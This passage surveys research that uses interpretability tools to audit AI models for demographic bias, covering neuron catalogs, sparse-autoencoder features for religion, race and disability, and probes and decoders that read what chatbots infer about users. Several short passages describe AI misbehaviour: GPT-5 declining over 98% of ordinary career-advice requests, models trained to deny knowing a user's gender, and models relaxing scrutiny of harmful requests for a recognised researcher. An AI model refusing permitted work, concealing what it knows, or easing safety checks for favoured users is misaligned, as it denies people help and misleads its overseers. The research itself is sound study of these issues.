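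OpenAI researchers used a harmless neuron to show that neurons of this kind can affect how CLIP classifies an image. A neuron for finance responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making that neuron fire. This makes the sensitive neurons worth testing, but the researchers did not report a comparable test of decisions about people. They noted that a neuron for a sensitive topic could also do some good, since one that responds to hate speech might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

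A short description of a neuron can miss what it mostly responds to, as one region neuron shows. The researchers labeled more than 400 pictures by hand without knowing how strongly each one made the neuron fire. The strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium strength, which is much more common, the neuron responded mostly to ethnicity. A description based on the top examples would have been something like "African flags and country names", and an auditor looking for race might have passed over it.

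What people could learn from the catalog also depended on their cultural knowledge. The researchers suspected subtle differences between CLIP's three neurons for different parts of Africa but didn't know enough to tell. The catalog was also incomplete. OpenAI's team never found a San Francisco neuron, even though CLIP could often recognize photos taken in the city, sometimes down to the neighborhood. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a missing entry that a model does not represent someone's home town.

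This work appeared in March 2021, before feature dictionaries became the usual way to list a language model's concepts, and CLIP is a small model by current standards. It still shows that sensitive categories can turn up in a list of learned units when nobody was looking for them.

### Neuronpedia

The best-known public catalog for language models is Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up features that researchers have extracted from open models. A typical entry has a machine-written description of the feature, the tokens it makes more or less likely to come next, and the share of text on which it fires.

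One Neuronpedia entry, for a feature of OpenAI's old model GPT-2 small, has descriptions from two language models. One is "gender disparities and social biases, particularly in relation to race and education". The other is shorter and does not mention education, so an auditor who wanted to know whether GPT-2 represents a person's schooling would get a hint only from the first. The feature fires on 0.307% of tokens, and it raises the chance of "disproportionately" and "disadvantaged" but also of "happiest" and "willing".

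Most entries describe what a text is about, which may have little to do with who wrote it. Neuronpedia describes another feature as "references to mental health topics". In job applications, a feature like that might fire as readily for a psychiatric nurse as for someone who mentions a depressive episode. Entries can also be too broad to help. Neuronpedia's description of a feature from a small GPT-2 dictionary covers demographics, medical conditions and discrimination on four grounds. If that feature lowered an applicant's score, the auditor would still have to find out which of these was responsible.

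### Religion and violence

Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, used Neuronpedia to ask whether language models link some religions with violence more than others. They picked 12 or 13 keywords for each of five religions and put them into short sentences such as "This is a church". They did the same with 12 words for violence, including "terrorist", "bomb" and "massacre". For each sentence they recorded the 20 features that fired most strongly. They then counted the features that appeared for both a religion and violence.

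Some models activate more features than others, so they divided each count by the model's average. If $n_r$ is the number of features that religion $r$ shares with violence, its index is

$$\text{VAI}_r = 100 \times \frac{n_r}{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{s} n_s}$$

where the sum runs over all five religions. An index of 100 is average for that model. The table gives the raw counts and, in the last column, the index for Islam.

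| Model | Islam | Christianity | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism | Index for Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 36 | 117 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 28 | 24 | 27 | 24 | 24 | 110 |
| GPT-2 small | 42 | 35 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 109 |

Islam shares the most features with violence in every model. This is hard to attribute to chance, although three of the five models belong to Google's Gemma 2 family and all five got the same keywords. The size of the effect is less clear. In Gemma-2-9B the other four religions all share exactly 17 features with violence, which suggests that most of the overlap comes from the common sentence frame "This is a ..." rather than from religion. Simbeck and Mahran expected some noise from the frame and argue that it affects all religions equally. If so,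 the index is not very informative, because it divides by an average made up mostly of features that come from the frame. The difference in feature counts between religions is a better guide. Islam has eight more than any other religion in Gemma-2-2B, but only one more than Judaism in Gemma-2-9B-IT and one more than three other religions in Llama-3.1-8B.

The figures for Gemma-2-9B, the model with the highest index, are also inconsistent. Simbeck and Mahran report that 18 different features fired across all the religious sentences, so Islam alone cannot share 22 features with violence unless the two figures count different things.

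Their second measure used the example texts that Neuronpedia stores for each feature. They calculated what percentage of these texts contained at least one of 12 crime-related words. Islam had the highest percentage in the three Gemma models (3.46% in Gemma-2-9B-IT, against 2.44% for Christianity), and Hinduism had the highest in the other two models. The two measures disagree for Llama-3.1-8B, where Hinduism shares the fewest features with violence but has the highest percentage of crime-related texts (4.44%, against 3.23% for Islam). The religion an auditor flagged in that model would therefore depend on which measure they used.

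Simbeck and Mahran searched the same texts for place names. Europe and North America came up most often for all five religions. Hinduism and Buddhism led in mentions of Asia, and Islam in mentions of the Middle East. In the abstract, they attribute the pattern largely to where believers live, but in the discussion they put more weight on media attention. The keyword lists can't show which explanation is right. For example, "Georgia" is on the lists for both Europe and Asia, so a text about the US state would count toward both.

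The researchers chose religion and violence in advance rather than discovering them through the features. Religion was also a familiar attribute to examine, since earlier studies they cite had found that models associate "Muslim" with "terrorist". The researchers did not test any outputs. They suggest that a recommender system could inherit the association without producing a biased sentence, which is plausible but untested. In these models, features for Islam overlap with features for violence somewhat more than features for other religions do, so a paired test on religion would be worth running.

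Simbeck and Mahran could have used the same catalog for a more open search, by taking the features that fired for Islam and for no other religion and reading their descriptions without looking for violence. That might have turned up associations with poverty, say, or with large families. In a companion study, *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), Mahran and Simbeck trained a small model on 37 novels by women writers such as Jane Austen and the Brontës. They again looked for categories they had named in advance, eleven in all, including marriage, class and scandal.

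### Disability, age and class

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, September 2026) added the steering test that the religion study lacked. It used three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and a benchmark of stereotypes in four languages. The study took its six categories, including age, disability and socioeconomic status, from the benchmark.

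In one of its questions, a grandfather and a grandson were trying to book a cab by phone, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The researchers compared the features that fire when the answer is "grandfather", the stereotyped answer, with those that fire when it is "grandson". For each category, they kept the three features that differed most at each layer and in each type of component. This gave them 1,741 features from Llama Scope, a published set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B.

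Neuronpedia had descriptions for only 139 of these, or 8%. Of those, 123 fitted the category the researchers had selected them for. The descriptions divided the categories more finely than the benchmark did. The disability features included 14 for depression, anxiety and mental health, 11 for chronic illness and accessibility, 8 for schizophrenia and psychosis, and 3 for autism and neurodevelopment. The socioeconomic status features included some for class labels such as "working" and "middle".

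This is a modest discovery, because the catalog revealed only narrower conditions within a category, "disability", that was already supplied. It could still matter in practice, because an auditor who tests for disability by mentioning a wheelchair would learn nothing about how a model treats people with schizophrenia.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues then switched off features one at a time and measured stereotyping on a separate benchmark. Switching off Llama Scope's disability features made Llama-3.1-8B more stereotyped, by an average of 0.280 on the benchmark's score. With a different set of dictionaries for the same model, the average effect was about zero. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off disability features made the model less stereotyped, by 0.090. A feature that fires for a stereotyped answer therefore doesn't necessarily promote the stereotype, and Llama Scope's disability features usually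 did not.

The disagreement over Llama-3.1-8B complicates audits because the model is the same and only the dictionaries differ. Those in Llama Scope use 50 features at a time, while the others use about 10,800 out of 32,768, which is hardly sparse. The dictionaries also differ in the languages and amount of text they were trained on, so the researchers could not isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, an auditor who removes a feature should repeat the experiment with another dictionary before drawing conclusions about the model.

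The benchmark measures a preference for stereotyped statements, so an employer would need a paired test to find out whether Llama-3.1-8B would score an applicant with schizophrenia lower than an otherwise identical one.

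## Race features in clinical notes and formal language as a stand-in

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) worked with real hospital records rather than sentences like "This is a church", which the religion study used. They followed one feature from the words that activate it to the model's answers about patients.

### A feature for Black identity

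Ahsan and Wallace used discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves the hospital, from a research database called MIMIC-III. They took one summary per patient, and all the patients were adults who had reported their race as White or Black. They ran the summaries through two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and used a published dictionary of about 16,000 features for a middle layer of each model. They recorded each feature's highest strength in each summary, then predicted race from these numbers with the same kind of penalized regression as in HypotheSAEs.

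Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, but in both models the feature that best predicted a patient's race was one for African-American ethnicity. That feature alone reached an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. This means that for a randomly chosen Black patient and White patient, the feature's peak activation is higher in the Black patient's summary 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, counting ties as half.

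These scores don't prove that the models infer race from other details. The 4.3% figure covers both groups together, and doctors may mention race more often when the patient is Black. If no White patients' summaries mentioned race, a feature that fired only on explicit mentions would score 0.63 if 26% of Black patients' summaries mentioned it, and 0.72 if 44% did.

The words that activated the feature are better evidence. It fired on "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). But it also fired on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that responds to a similar mix of terms in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One of the passages that activated it most was about a woman whose son was in prison.

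Ahsan and Wallace started with race and discovered the link to incarceration by reading the text the feature fired on. The stereotype is old, but the words in that text suggest tests that an audit of race would not include, such as whether a model treats a patient differently because a relative is in prison. They did not try this test. They also did not pursue the other features that predicted race, including one for family relationships and one for notes that describe a patient as "interactive".

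### Vehicle repairs and heart valves

Ahsan and Wallace first had to deal with misleading feature descriptions. One feature often fired on text about replacing heart valves and tubes, but Neuronpedia described it as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" because the description was based on general text about things like replacing computer drives. A feature described as being about highway development fired on medical uses of words such as "bypass", and one described as being about stock management fired on scheduling and discharge.

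An auditor who found a feature labeled "highway development" among those that lower a patient's priority would probably dismiss it as noise. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new descriptions of the features from the clinical text. It described the highway feature as "vascular access, dialysis, or blood flow-related terms".

But new descriptions may not carry over to other medical text. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, described the features of a medical search system using one collection of texts, then had a language model predict from the descriptions where each feature would fire. The correlation between prediction and firing was 0.44 on that collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase,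 and whose descriptions were about the sentence's content. These features failed to fire on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English rewording. That ratio is an upper bound because Karne selected the features using English and Russian, but the descriptions gave no indication of the problem. A hospital that audits notes in several languages could find a feature in some languages and miss it in others.

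Another option is to train the dictionary on medical text, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) does for the same two Gemma models. The resulting features include one for taste sensations and one that fires on mentions of a prolapsed heart valve or uterus.

### Strengthening the feature

To find out whether the Black-identity feature affects answers, Ahsan and Wallace turned to steering. They gave the models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no, and then explain its answer. While it processed the text, the researchers raised the feature's strength $z_r$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of the strongest feature's strength:

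$$z_r' = z_r + \alpha \max_i z_i$$

The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White identity lowered it by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

Race would probably matter much less in normal use. Ahsan and Wallace used 100 other accounts to choose the $\alpha$ that produced the most "yes" answers relative to the loss in fluency, so the steering was strong by design. The comparison with White identity is also uneven. They found no middle-layer feature for White as a race alone, because the candidates also fired on phrases like "white blood cell", so they used features from later layers. In the larger model, they also set $\alpha$ 15 times as high as for the Black-identity feature.

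A bigger problem is that the feature responds to gunshot wounds and fights as well as to race. Strengthening it may have made the models more likely to predict violence regardless of the race they assigned to the patient. In the larger model, "yes" answers rose by 80 points, but only 78% of the outputs described the patient as Black, so at least a few answers changed in outputs that did not. A paired test would have helped separate the two explanations, but Ahsan and Wallace did not run one for belligerence.

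None of the models' explanations mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model changed its answer to "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. Ahsan and Wallace conclude that such explanations are unfaithful. If the feature affected the answers through violence rather than race, leaving race out would be less of an omission. But a doctor reading the explanations still could not have told that the researchers had changed the answer by strengthening this feature.

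### Removing it

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by setting the feature to zero. First they asked the models to invent short case descriptions, or vignettes, of patients with a given condition, and to include each patient's race. They chose conditions on which the feature fired strongly and generated 500 vignettes for each. For comparison, they tried adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

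| Condition (model) | Black patients, original | With instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the feature worked better than the instruction in all three cases. This was fairly easy to achieve, because a model without its main feature for African-American identity will write about fewer African-American patients. The right percentage is also unclear for conditions that really are more common among Black women.

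The second set of tasks was closer to clinical use. The models read an account of a hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions, or read a case from a dataset called Q-Pain and decided whether to offer pain medication. Each text came in two versions that differed in the patient's stated race (and, in Q-Pain, also in the name). The researchers measured the average gap in log-odds:

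$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{Black})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{White})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{White})}$$

This time they removed every feature whose clinical description concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

| Task (model) | Gap before | Effect of removal on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 0.15 | none |
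| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 0.18 | 0.03 smaller |
| Pain medication (2B) | 0.17 | none |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 0.51 | 0.05 smaller |
| Pain medication (9B) | −0.20 | none |

All five gaps were statistically significant. The largest, 0.51, would turn a 50% chance of "yes" for a White patient into about 62% for a Black one. On pain medication, the smaller model favored Black patients and the larger one favored White patients. Removing the race features closed at most a sixth of any gap, and removing them in five layers at once worked no better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, on cocaine, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for White patients than for Black ones.

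The race features mostly did not explain the differences that the paired test found. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases race is more spread out and entangled with clinical concepts, in which case removing it would damage the medical reasoning too. The dictionaries may also have lost some of the information about race.

In Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, Ahsan describes a tool in which a race feature would "light up" to warn a doctor that race is informing the output. This proposed use of the method is doubtful because switching off any one race feature had little effect on the answer in the realistic tasks. A lit-up feature would show that the model encodes the patient's race, but not that it used race in its recommendation.

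### Race across many neurons

In an earlier study from the same group, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues could reliably alter a patient's gender by changing activations in a small part of a model. Information about race was spread more widely through the model, according to the summary of that study in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026).

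In *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied individual neurons in three models from the US, France and China. They trained probes for race and ethnicity, then searched the last four layers for neurons that write in the probe's direction. To interpret a neuron, they listed the words it makes more likely.

In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron for Asian identity promotes "China" and "Beijing", while another promotes surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". One neuron for Black identity promotes "Jamaica", "Louisiana" and "Jazz", and another promotes "African" and "Afro". In the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B, a neuron for Black identity promotes "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". All three models have neurons for Native Americans that promote colonial vocabulary. Hu and colleagues conclude that race is distributed over many units, which represent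 different aspects of it. They can't say how many units are involved, because they examined only the 20 best candidates for each group and ignored the earlier layers.

Hu and colleagues trained separate probes on clinical sentences that state a patient's race and on sentences that only hint at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. In the sentences that only hint at race, the direction for White patients pointed to "Russian" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in that data. A patient's language would be a useful addition to an auditor's list, since an audit that only swaps the words "Black" and "White" would not reveal how a model treats a Russian speaker.

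Hu and colleagues also asked the models to guess race from the hints alone. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed groups of neurons so that they suppressed the words they normally promote. Reversing the neurons for explicit Asian labels corrected about 80% of Llama's mistakes. Reversing those for Asian countries and languages corrected fewer, even though they had been more active, so high activity was a poor guide to influence, as it was with the clinical features. The corrections are less impressive than they look, because a model that can no longer answer "Asian" has only two options left, one of which is right. The study did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or treatment.

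### Formal language

An inventory's entries about race may also be the wrong ones for an auditor to read. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether one can remove a model's stereotypes about jobs without damaging its ability to recognize which groups a name suggests. Their main model was the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

Each prompt listed eight words and asked the model to write a label after each one. Some lists contained first names, from a set of 400, and others contained job titles such as "nurse" and "CEO", from a set of 41. The labels were four races, two genders or, for jobs only, five levels of education. For names there is a usual answer, so Shan and Mueller measured accuracy. For jobs they measured how far the model's labels were from a reference distribution:

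$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_c P(c) \log_2 \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of answers that give a job the label $c$. The reference $R(c)$ is an even split for race and gender. For education, it comes from US labor statistics. A model that always gives a job the same label scores 1 for gender and 2 for race.

They ranked features in two main ways, by estimated effect on the answer and by how closely the feature's strength correlated with a demographic label, and removed the top 100 per layer. Removing the features that most affected the race labels of names cut the racial skew for jobs by 34%, from 0.910 to 0.599, while accuracy on names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. The equivalent removal for gender cut the skew by only 6%, from 0.686 to 0.644.

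Removing the features that correlated with race raised the skew by 24% instead of lowering it. Searching an inventory for entries about race is closer to this second approach, since it also looks for features that correlate with a group.

The result for education was the opposite. When Shan and Mueller removed the features with the largest effect on the answer, the distance between the model's answers and the labor statistics grew by 75.5%. The model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many jobs. For teachers, it had chosen a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% before the removal, but afterward it always chose a bachelor's. Removing the correlated features instead reduced the distance by 31%.

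Shan and Mueller describe five of the most influential features for race and gender. These respond to time frames, dates, technical terms and two kinds of programming syntax, and surprisingly, none is about a demographic group. The researchers argue that the model treats formal, academic and technical language as a sign of competence, and associates competence with some groups more than others. Formality would then be a stand-in for race and gender, one they discovered rather than specified, since they had supplied only the demographic labels.

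This lead is interesting, but a simpler explanation fits the experiment about as well. The prompts contained no formal or informal writing to compare, only lists of names and jobs with strict instructions about hyphens and line breaks. Features for numbers and code may help the model produce a formatted list. Removing the influential features made the output about 30% less predictable to another language model on average, which suggests that they partly help with formatting. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every removal the researchers tried for race increased racial skew. The feature descriptions might also be wrong for this kind of text, just as "vehicle maintenance" was wrong for text about heart surgery.

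Shan and Mueller also tested gender on 240 sentences in which a pronoun goes against the stereotype for a job. Removing the influential features raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. But other ways of choosing features, including correlation, did nearly as well (78.3% to 78.9%), so this result isn't evidence that the formal-language features play a special role.

An auditor can easily test the effect of formality by rewriting the same application in formal and casual English, keeping every fact, and comparing the decisions. Black-box methods have shown that some models react to the formality of writing, so the test is worth running whatever these features turn out to represent.

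## What chat models infer about their users

Users seldom tell a chatbot their age, religion or income, but they leave hints. In an example from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar may get the rate for the euro. Researchers call a model's representation of its user the *user model*. An auditor would like to know what it contains, because a model that infers the right currency from a hint could also infer that a user is Muslim or a single parent and give them different advice.

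### A dashboard built on probes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, showed people parts of a chatbot's internal model of them while they chatted with it. The chatbot was Meta's open model Llama-2-Chat-13B, and the attributes studied were age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers found very few real conversations labeled with these attributes, so they had two language models play users with a given attribute, which produced 13,900 conversations. To read a user's age, they appended the sentence "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and applied a probe to the activations at its last token. On conversations not used in training, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

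Nineteen people then used the dashboard while asking for a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They could correct an attribute the model had inferred about them and have the chatbot answer again, steered toward the corrected attribute. In a separate test with 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 correctly matched pairs of steered answers to the kinds of user they were meant for on at least 28 questions for each attribute. Some effects of steering were hard to foresee. The model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers steered it toward a user of low socioeconomic status, it said no direct flights were available.

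The probes' accuracy can't establish that the model represents its user. In a talk, Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked whether a probe that reads "wealthy" from "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" captures the user or merely the words. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers only on the wording of the same conversations, and they did about as well as the probes (92% to 98%). Garg points out that the model may still represent its user. The Hawaii answer is better evidence that it does, because changing the model internally altered what it told the user.

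### Names, jobs and emoji

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on explicit statements and then tested them on indirect cues. They wrote 2,500 synthetic dialogues covering every combination of male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor. A typical user says "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". The neighbor is included so that the probe learns to separate the user from other people in the conversation. On such statements the probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 in three open models (Magistral, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS) and above 0.92 in a much smaller one, OLMo2.

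The same probes responded when users gave only a name or a job. In Magistral, the gender probe separated men's first names from women's with an AUROC of 0.989, and the race probe separated surnames most common among Black Americans from those most common among White Americans with an AUROC of 0.984. For jobs, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probe readings with US labor statistics. In this table, 1 would mean that the model ranks the jobs exactly as the statistics do.

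| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral | 0.785 | 0.430 |

A user who mentions a job that mostly women do gets a more female reading, even if he is a man. The pattern probably comes from the training text. OLMo2's training data is public, and the model's gender readings for jobs closely tracked the share of women among people described doing each job in that data (a correlation of 0.795).

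The models' answers also varied with these hints. GPT-OSS suggested dance and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a stored note about the sports a user likes, then had it choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female occupation. It recommended the male one in 82.7% of cases when the sports were associated with men and in 62.5% when they were associated with women. Yet when users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined over 98% of the time and asked for more context, so an audit that tested only stated gender would have had almost no recommendations to compare.

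These results don't connect the advice to the representations. GPT-5's activations aren't public, and a sport might suggest an occupation without any inference about gender. In the open models, the steering that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe changed guesses about the user, such as their first name or their parents' country of origin, rather than advice.

*What gives you away*, a 2026 forum post, examines subtler cues. Its author trained probes like the dashboard's on a small Llama model and made 520 pairs of short messages that differed in one detail. Adding one emoji changed the gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the education reading, typos tended to lower it, and British spelling had almost no effect. In one pair, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence, and adding an emoji made the answer focus more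 on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the gender reading back to male undid the change. This is only one example, but it suggests an easy paired test.

The probe's gender reading for a neutral message was 94% male, and "As a mum of three" only lowered it to about 50%. Commenters suspected that the probe was at fault, and they may be partly right. But when the author asked the model directly for the user's gender after a neutral message, it also answered "male" 78% of the time.

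### Revealed beliefs

A researcher has to train a separate probe for every attribute. Choi and colleagues at the AI research lab Transluce trained a decoder instead. The decoder is a copy of the language model under study that takes the model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

To train and grade the decoder, they had to know what the model had inferred, which can differ from who the user is. If a model treats a man as a woman, its answers depend on the mistake and not on the man. They therefore defined a *revealed belief*, which is what the model's answers imply about the user. For nationality, they might add the question of where to renew a driver's license. If the model names an office in Tokyo, it has revealed "Japanese". A second language model judges which value each answer assumes, choosing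 from a list of options. Because its verdict can depend on the order of the options, the researchers average over several orders and several answers:

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P_{ij}(a)$$

Here $P_{ij}(a)$ is the probability that the judge gives to value $a$ for answer $i$ with the options in order $j$, $N$ is the number of answers, and $m$ is the number of orders. The decoder should name the value with the highest $p(a)$.

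The training data covers 80 attribute categories, such as how often the user exercises, each with 3 to 20 values. In one example, a hidden instruction tells the model that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. Choi and colleagues kept a pair of instruction and question only if the model's revealed belief matched the instruction and was stronger than without it. They made the comparison because models have default assumptions and tend to assume, for instance, that a user is in the US. The decoder received only the activations from the user's question, so it could not get the answer directly from the instruction.

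The decoder was trained on 74 categories and tested on six it had not been trained on: gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status. On these six, it did about as well as asking the model directly about the user, or better. Asking directly worked better on a harder synthetic test, in which users described themselves through stereotypes and there were more than 60 possible countries, occupations and religions.

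Choi and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the decoder reads. They adjusted the activations until the decoder's answer changed, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, and checked whether the model's answers changed too. The model's answers usually changed when the decoder read every layer. They changed much less with a decoder that read a single middle layer, even though it was about as good at reading attributes. An auditor could easily mistake that decoder's readings for evidence of what the model uses.

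Arora and colleagues looked for individual neurons behind a model's inferences about gender, country, occupation and religion. They call their dataset relatively contrived because it forces the model to state these attributes in a made-up biography.

### Real conversations

Most of this evidence comes from invented users with obvious attributes. For a more realistic test, Choi and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people who had filled in a survey about themselves. They had Llama-3.1-8B write a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary for each user, and kept the conversations in which both implied the same gender. They treated that gender as what the model had inferred about the user. The decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the gender the model had inferred 73% of the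 time.

The 73% figure matters more for an audit because it concerns how the model treats the user. A probe trained on users' actual gender was worse at predicting the model's revealed belief, so users' actual attributes can be the wrong labels for training such a probe.

The researchers could not repeat the test for other attributes because they found suitable questions only for gender, and none at all for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. A suitable question must reveal what the model has inferred about the user without pushing it toward one answer, and most questions did push it. When asked for a story about the user, for example, the model almost always made the main character female. For age, region, employment and marital status, the researchers could only compare the decoder's output with users' survey answers. They did not test religion on real conversations.

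Probes trained on artificial data can do poorly on natural conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages with explicit cues about the user. The probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 when predicting what the models inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did generalize from statements to names and jobs, but names and jobs are much stronger hints than most conversations contain.

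In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) doubt that models infer much from one real conversation. They had Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, infer seven attributes of PRISM users. It did better than always naming the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. It scored 58.8 on religion and 58.3 on marital status, while naming the largest group scored 59.9 and 59.3. Probes on two smaller models beat simple baselines in some layers, but their scores were low.

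They then added questions about salary, benefits, and medical, legal and political matters to the end of real conversations. Answers differed most by region, religion and ethnicity, though the differences were small. Average salary advice differed by at most $571 between the most distinct groups, but it could differ by up to $20,000 for individual conversations.

Conversation topics affected the model's salary recommendations more than users' demographics did. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and conversations about job searches led to lower ones. Younger users talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they get slightly lower figures. The topic is then a proxy for age, even if the model never represents the user as young. Topics explain only part of the group differences, since adding them to the regression reduced the influence of demographic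 attributes by a median of 14%.

Models were also more likely to tell people who had discussed pets to see a doctor. Few auditors would have thought to test for pet ownership, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found this pattern from the models' outputs alone.

### Health, family and immigration status

Conversations can reveal a user's health and family situation. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that inferences from the text of such conversations were 95% accurate for mental health conditions (in 234 conversations), 93% for whether the user has children (117) and 94% for marital status (107). Only one conversation led to an inference about physical health, and none led to an inference about pregnancy.

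These figures describe what the text gives away. They leave open whether a chat model represents the attribute while it answers some other question, and the evidence on that is patchy:

| Attribute of the user | Evidence from activations |
|---|---|
| Religion | Transluce decoder on synthetic users |
| Marital status, region, employment | The same, plus a comparison with survey answers in real conversations |
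| Mood | Probes in *What gives you away*, and an "emotional state" category in the work of Holmov and colleagues |
| Parenthood | Only as a hint about gender ("mum of three") |
| Physical health, disability, pregnancy, immigration status | None found |

The last row is based on a limited search of work up to December 2026. Transluce's 80 categories may include some of these attributes, but the reported tests do not cover them. Mood is a weak substitute for health, and according to the forum post, the mood probe only partly separates the user's own emotions from the tone of the conversation. A probe for illness would have the same problem when a user asks about a parent's dementia. For migrants, PRISM would be a reasonable place to start because it records where users were born and where they live, though not their legal status.

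### Answering a question or discovering an attribute

Testers are unlikely to think of some of the user attributes that change a model's behavior. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognize the user as a particular AI researcher.

The Transluce decoder would probably not have found this by itself. In its reading tests, the researchers named each attribute, including the held-out ones, and offered a set of possible values. The decoder still saves an auditor a lot of work, because the auditor can check a long list of attributes without collecting labels for each. An auditor could also ask what the model assumes about the user in general. Choi and colleagues included such a question in their steering examples, but they graded the decoder's readings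 only on named attributes.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to answer a much wider range of questions. One test used models that other researchers had trained to treat every user as the same gender and to deny knowing it. The decoder revealed the gender more often than any earlier method that reads a model's internals, but again in reply to a direct question.

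A direct question to a decoder can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, warn that a decoder asked whether a model represents its user as Russian could guess. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite problem, blind spots, in which a fine-tuned decoder does not report a concept that is present in the activations.

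Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool that describes a model's activations without researchers having to ask a specific question. One language model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The tool resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a few paragraphs of English in place of the feature strengths.

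The tool helped the team discover an attribute. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The team suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

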